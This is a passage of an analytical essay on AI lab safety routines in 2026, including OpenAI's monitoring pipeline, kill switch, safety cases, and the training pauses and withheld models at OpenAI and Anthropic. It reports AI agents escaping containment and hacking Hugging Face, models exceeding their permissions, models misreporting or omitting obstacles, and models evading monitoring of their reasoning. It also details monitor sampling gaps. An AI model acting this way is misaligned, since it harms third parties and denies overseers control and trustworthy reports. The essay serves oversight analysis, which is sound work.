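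OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient, and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as the ones it released. Both answers could be true. A computer can put a hundred thousand questions to a model overnight, so a shorter test may cover more than a long one did in 2023. But some problems emerge only when people spend weeks trying things nobody had planned. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing, so a tester with less than a week would have missed them.

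Automation would be a good explanation for shorter testing if OpenAI had first shown that the faster tests find what the slower ones found, for example by running both on the same model. If managers set the release date first and staff then found tests that fit the schedule, the routine had decayed, even if the automated tests were good.

OpenAI has since added checks at other stages. In July 2026, it acknowledged that its tests had missed the kinds of failure that led it to pause its long-running model. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published that November, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before each new stage and acknowledges that the requirements slow releases.

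### OpenAI's monitoring

The most expensive addition is continuous monitoring, which OpenAI expanded after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the routine. Lightweight detectors constantly check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which look for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

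This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue a training run, so an unresolved doubt is supposed to be enough to stop it. Challenger's engineers were instead expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

OpenAI's monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. With a fixed budget, OpenAI would have to cut that activity by a sixth to make room for the monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing power it monitors. Monitoring adds 2% to the company's use of computing power if that share is a tenth, and 10% if it is half. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI is giving up, which makes the monitoring weaker evidence of its sincerity.

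The figure happens to match the one promised to the Superalignment team, but OpenAI allocates the computing power differently. Every covered job includes the computing power for the monitor, so nobody has to request it each week. A manager who wanted to save money would have to switch the monitor off, exempt some of the work or make the checks less thorough. These are deliberate acts that leave a record, whereas a team can lose its budget through a series of refused requests that nobody adds up.

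The routine was tested in September 2026, when a model in training got around its internet restrictions. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But an automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff overran it by about two hours. Detection and the first response were quick, but the process failed at halting the run, which was the costly step for the company.

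Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then revised its procedures for intervening. In November it introduced Control Room, which cuts a job off from the model instead of relying on the job's own software to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that this takes at most 35 seconds and that Control Room refuses every request if it breaks down. A breakdown therefore stops research, which gives everybody at the company a reason to keep the system working.

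CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring system gives the instruction. Most of the delay in September came after a person had seen the alert. A faster switch helps if that person was waiting for a stop that never came, but much less if they were unsure whether they were allowed to halt an expensive run.

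### Results without authority, and paperwork

OpenAI's system pages the research team, among others, when it raises an alert. The team's members know best what the model was supposed to be doing, so it is sensible to include them, but they probably want the run to continue, and they have a say in whether the alert is false. As a launch approaches, the standard for dismissing an alert could slip from "conclusively" false to "probably" false without anybody rewriting the rule. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom, quoted by The Next Web, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but expected its durability to depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

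Safety cases can decay into paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence but had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved treated the document as a formality because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for more than 30 years was safe. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

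Hospitals offer better evidence of what happens when a useful form becomes compulsory. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8% when eight hospitals adopted a short checklist for operations. Ontario later made hospitals report whether they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) found that deaths at 101 hospitals went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance, although the hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time. Some surgical teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt. But the 2009 study had no comparison group, so the checklist may never have been as effective as it first appeared.

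OpenAI now runs both risks with its own documents. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. The rule is hard to evade, since Control Room can block unauthorised jobs. But a researcher who wants to start work on Monday needs an approved document by then, and the quickest way to get one is to copy the last one that passed. OpenAI already requires approval, although its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that full safety cases are still an aspiration and that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

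### Routines that work as designed and miss the danger

A more serious objection to costly routines is that staff can perform them perfectly and learn nothing about the real danger, as in means–ends decoupling. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, rust began clogging the filters in the radiation monitors around 1999. Workers who had changed the filters about once a month eventually had to change them every other day. They kept doing so, but the rust was coming from a hole in the top of the reactor that the plant didn't discover until 2002. Leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. INPO and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both inspected the plant throughout this period.

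OpenAI's monitoring missed the attack on Hugging Face because the company had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the monitors were not active in the evaluation where the attack began. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a check of this result. OpenAI also built the new system knowing what had happened, so the replay is much better evidence that the system would catch a repeat of the same attack than that it would catch a different one.

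The problem in September lay in OpenAI's safety case, which had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The model did reach the internet. Mediafax adds that OpenAI then found earlier cases that the monitoring had not flagged at the expected severity. An agent's failure to get the information it was seeking was sometimes taken as a sign that it had not got out, although an agent that escapes is uncontained whether or not it finds anything useful.

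OpenAI partly guards against dangers that nobody anticipated by using random checks. Diario TI reports that the company sends a random 5% of the activity that its cheap detectors classify as harmless to the next, more careful stage. If the detectors cannot detect some new kind of misbehaviour but the next stage would recognise it, each occurrence has a 5% chance of being caught. The chance of catching at least one case is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%, after 14 occurrences, and it takes 45 occurrences to reach 90%. Random checks are therefore useful for discovering common problems, but they offer little protection against misbehaviour that could cause a disaster the first time it occurs.

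The more careful stage can also miss problems. It relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and The Next Web cites OpenAI's finding that such monitoring can teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that all of its methods have limits, including fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

The expense still has a point, because the September alert was real and the run would presumably have gone on for much longer without the monitor. But the 20% only reflects how much OpenAI spends on monitoring, so it doesn't measure how many problems there were to find.

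### What a routine needs besides cost

The most useful addition to a safety routine is a regular attempt to defeat it. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover American investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Millions of passengers were queuing and taking off their shoes at the time, but watching them would not have revealed the failure. A lab can run a similar test by planting simulated misbehaviour in ordinary training runs without telling the staff on duty. A single unannounced drill might have shown that the automatic stop didn't work before it failed on a real model. OpenAI says it is investing in automated attacks on its own security boundaries, which would test the equipment, but a drill also tests whether a tired employee will halt a valuable run at night.

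A safety routine also needs an owner who doesn't benefit from the launch and can stop the work without asking permission. On the aircraft carriers, everyone on deck could stop work this way, and a policy of not punishing mistakes protected that authority. If an engineer pauses a run over a false alarm and her next performance review mentions the lost week, her colleagues will learn not to pause a run until they are certain something is wrong.

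Staff must be able to change a routine that has stopped being useful, or they will end up defending it for the sake of their jobs. The stake that keeps a good routine alive can preserve a useless one just as well. Dropping a routine, like rewriting a rule, can therefore be either erosion or learning, and dated records would help to show which:

| Routine | How it decays | What the records could show |
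|---|---|---|
| Reserved computing power | Managers refuse requests one at a time | Computing power delivered each month, compared with the promise |
| Tests before release | The launch date determines how long they last | Days of testing for each model, and problems found after release that a longer test would have caught |
| Monitoring | Staff dismiss alerts too easily, or exempt some work | Share of alerts dismissed in the weeks before a launch, compared with other weeks |
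| Safety cases | Researchers copy old documents | How often reviewers reject one, and how much of the text is new |

A lab could publish most of these figures without revealing how its models work. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't said how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. A low number of stops would be hard to interpret alone, since it could mean that the models behave well or that nobody dares to stop a job. It would be much more informative alongside the results of unannounced drills.

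## Pauses and withheld models in 2026

Labs rarely disclose how often their staff halt an ordinary job, but OpenAI and Anthropic reported several much larger halts in 2026. In each case, the company held back a model or a training run that it wanted.

| When | What the company held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos Preview from general customers | No end date |
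| Summer | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| August | OpenAI slows the development and release of Astra | 7 August to 3 September |
| September | OpenAI stops training its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | A successor came out on 17 November |
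| November | Anthropic delays its next large training run | At least six weeks |

### Triggers and costs

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It gave up sales to everyone else, though the restriction also advertised the model's capabilities.

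In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI immediately stopped its models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then restored the work one job at a time. A separate problem followed on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest danger level for cyber attacks. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios explains in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

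On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports an outside estimate that investigating the July attack used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. The estimate leaves out the engineers' time and the delayed research, which probably cost much more. OpenAI issued the announcement in the company's name, so outsiders don't know who proposed the pause or whether anybody opposed it.

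Anthropic disclosed its own pauses at the end of August. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company had stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents it reported in July, and briefly stopped its in-house tests too. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning, most of which had resumed by the announcement. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could go back, which is a better design than a fixed period because a team can't return just by waiting.

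OpenAI's September pause began when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It told the public more than three weeks later, when it also said it had barred internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

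OpenAI had also spent its August pause hardening and attacking its research environments. Unless engineers introduced all of these flaws afterwards, the company resumed training in August with some of them still in place. The September pause was therefore useful, but it also showed that the first had ended too early.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests rather than an incident. The model sometimes exceeded its permissions and failed to disclose its actions accurately, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less "lazy", giving up less often when a task got hard. Persistence makes a model more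 useful to customers but also more likely to exceed its limits, so OpenAI was holding back something customers wanted.

On 17 November OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports. The company therefore went two to seven weeks longer than planned without a new flagship, depending on when in October it had meant to launch one. GPT-6.2 Astra also cost customers 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, the version on sale since September.

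One weakness of the new models resembled a reason for withholding the old one. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, in two tests. OpenAI added instructions to its programming tool that reduce these omissions. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also quotes the company's safety report as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

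These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI withheld, so they can't show whether the company changed its standard for release between September and November. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's and GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. If GPT-6.2 Astra did clearly better, the company fixed the problem and upheld the norm, but if the two models did about equally well, it dropped the norm in less than two months.

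By December OpenAI was training and releasing models again, while Anthropic was waiting until January to start its next large run. Both companies also had stronger models they had not released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and that some want to stop training new models altogether. The companies have considered keeping such models for their own use. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed out to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Withholding a model from customers prevents them from misusing it, but the model that did most of the damage in July was one OpenAI used only internally.

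### Did the norm hold?

The companies may have made these decisions because their safety norms held under pressure, because an accident revived norms that had weakened, or because they feared regulators, courts and customers.

The best evidence that the norms held comes from before the July attack. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and OpenAI appears to have paused and then resumed internal use of its long-running model before its agents reached Hugging Face. The rule that slowed Astra also predates the attack. OpenAI applied it because it could not exclude critical capabilities, though it could have decided that the evidence for them was too uncertain to count.

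The accident better explains the breadth of what followed. OpenAI told reporters that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini. But in its own announcement, it named the attack first among the developments that had made the work urgent. The company also extended its monitoring, at considerable expense, from the riskiest work to all reinforcement learning and tests in which its stronger models used tools. OpenAI may well have been planning this already, but it seems to have accepted the expense because of the accident.

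The order of events is less clear at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company began moving the 150 engineers in April, three months before it disclosed any intrusion, so the transfers can't all have been a response to the July disclosures. The training pause fits the accident explanation better, because Anthropic paused after its models had taken unauthorised actions, to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

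Outside pressure was strong. In August, American lawmakers stepped up their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public, and Nolan describes them as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, but another found them credible, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

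Fear of outsiders doesn't easily explain a pause they knew nothing about. Axios reported that in August Anthropic was still arguing that its safeguards prevented the sort of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. If Anthropic's own pauses began soon after the July disclosures, some of its training was already on hold when it made that argument. That would make its private conduct look better but its public position look worse. Anthropic might reply that it was referring to a pause prompted by what models could do, whereas it paused its own training to fix problems after particular incidents.

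The events of the autumn are also hard to explain by fear alone. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the day after California sued it, although it must have been preparing the launch for some time. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time on 24 November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, and Amodei announced the six-week delay six days later, which was a bad time to disappoint investors. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay to Mills, so it may have made the decision before the price fell. The company also said that the delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to the Greek site InfoCom.

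Staff pressure doesn't fit neatly into any of the three explanations. Some people in the industry credited the August pauses to the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier". If they were right, colleagues' disapproval was enforcing a norm, but many signers may have signed because the accident had alarmed them.

Dated internal records would help show which of the three explanations is right, and so will the companies' behaviour once the accident is further in the past. More public statements won't settle the question, because a company would describe its motives the same way under all three.

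| Explanation | Records that would support it | What to expect if 2027 brings no new accident |
|---|---|---|
| The norm held | Managers stopped valuable work before July over problems that outsiders never learned of | The companies stop as readily as in 2026 |
| The accident revived it | Managers refused requests for more monitoring before July and approved them afterwards | Stops become rarer and shorter, even when tests give similar results |
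| Outsiders forced it | Managers discussed lawsuits, bills or customers when they chose what to pause | Stops follow legal and commercial threats rather than test results |

Axios reports that every major lab disclosed incidents at around the same time, which rules out a useful comparison between labs that had accidents and labs that did not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions to slow down. Predictability would also help show why labs pause. If a lab said in advance which test result would stop a run, outsiders could see whether that result was enough to stop it without an accident or a lawsuit.

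### How long care lasts after an accident

Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied drug companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015). They found that serious errors turned a company's attention towards safety, but that it drifted back towards innovation over time, which made another serious error more likely. On this account, the cycle happens without companies deciding that safety matters less, because new products take up more of their attention once nothing has gone wrong for a while.

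*Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, is more encouraging. It found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. But a launch failure is hard to overlook, whereas an AI developer may not notice that its agent has broken into another company's computers, in which case it can't learn from the failure.

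NASA shows how an organisation can remember one lesson and forget another. After losing Challenger in 1986, it grounded the shuttles for 32 months, redesigned the booster joints and set up a new safety office. It then flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke apart during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch.

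The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had come loose on many earlier flights, although the design did not allow for it, and that NASA had begun to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers decided they didn't need them. NASA was also under pressure to meet a deadline for building the International Space Station. The new booster joints had worked, but NASA had lost the habit of treating unexpected damage as a reason to stop.

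Some of OpenAI's reforms could likewise outlast others. Its block on internet access and its faster off switch are technical controls that may keep working after everyone has forgotten why the company installed them. Its willingness to give up 11 days of training because one agent escaped depends on people and is much easier to lose.

No study has established how long this kind of care usually lasts. BP promised to put safety first after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and the Deepwater Horizon disaster came five years later. In 1977, the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that famous bridge failures had occurred about 30 years apart since 1847, roughly the time one generation of designers takes to replace another. These cases are subject to selection bias because they leave out organisations that stayed careful. The intervals also overstate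 how long care lasted, because an organisation can be careless for years before it has an accident.

AI labs may forget past incidents faster than NASA because they hire so quickly. If Anthropic keeps doubling its staff every eight months and nobody leaves, the people who worked there in July 2026 will be half of the company by March 2027 and an eighth of it by July 2028. New incidents could keep the memory fresh, but a lab that needs regular incidents to stay careful is not very safe.

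### Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's case for gradual release

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left after more than three years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises his argument. He wrote that OpenAI fixes problems after they emerge, and that working this way guarantees periodic failures. He wants labs to learn from aviation and nuclear engineering, which use several layers of protection so that no single mistake causes a disaster. In his view, OpenAI and its rivals work "with far less redundancy and rigor", even though permanently losing control of AI would be worse than any meltdown.

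He is criticizing iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems in stages, but there is a serious case for it. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand the technology and adapt, whereas a lab that worked in secret would confront them with a very powerful system all at once. Nobody can predict everything that millions of users will do with a model. A lab can also be too cautious, as in Altman's example of GPT-2, which OpenAI held back and which turned out to be fairly harmless.

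Robinson's stronger point is that AI labs could use lessons that others have already learned from failure. He can't be asking for an industry that never learns from its own failures, because aviation and nuclear power also learned a great deal from their disasters. How much his point matters depends on how often a failure is irreversible. In its lawsuit, California counts at least 80 incidents at OpenAI. If each had an independent one in a thousand chance of doing permanent, catastrophic harm, the chance of at least one catastrophe among 80 would be about 8%. If the chance were one in a hundred, it would be 55%. Trial and error works well for a chatbot that gives bad advice, because the company can correct it the next day, but it works poorly when the first error could do catastrophic harm that can't be undone.

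Developers also learn little from gradual release about accidents that happen before a release, and the incidents of July and September both happened during testing or training. OpenAI has moved some way towards Robinson's position. In September it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, so they would have to argue that the run is safe before anything has gone wrong.

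During the September pause, OpenAI had agents attack its research environments. They found several ways out that no model in training was known to have used, and OpenAI closed them without waiting for an accident. OpenAI already had warning signs before July and could have run the exercise then, but it did so only after two escapes. That delay supports Robinson's description of the company, though the exercise itself is close to what he recommends. Repeating it before each large training run, even after a year without incidents, would be the clearest break from the pattern he describes.
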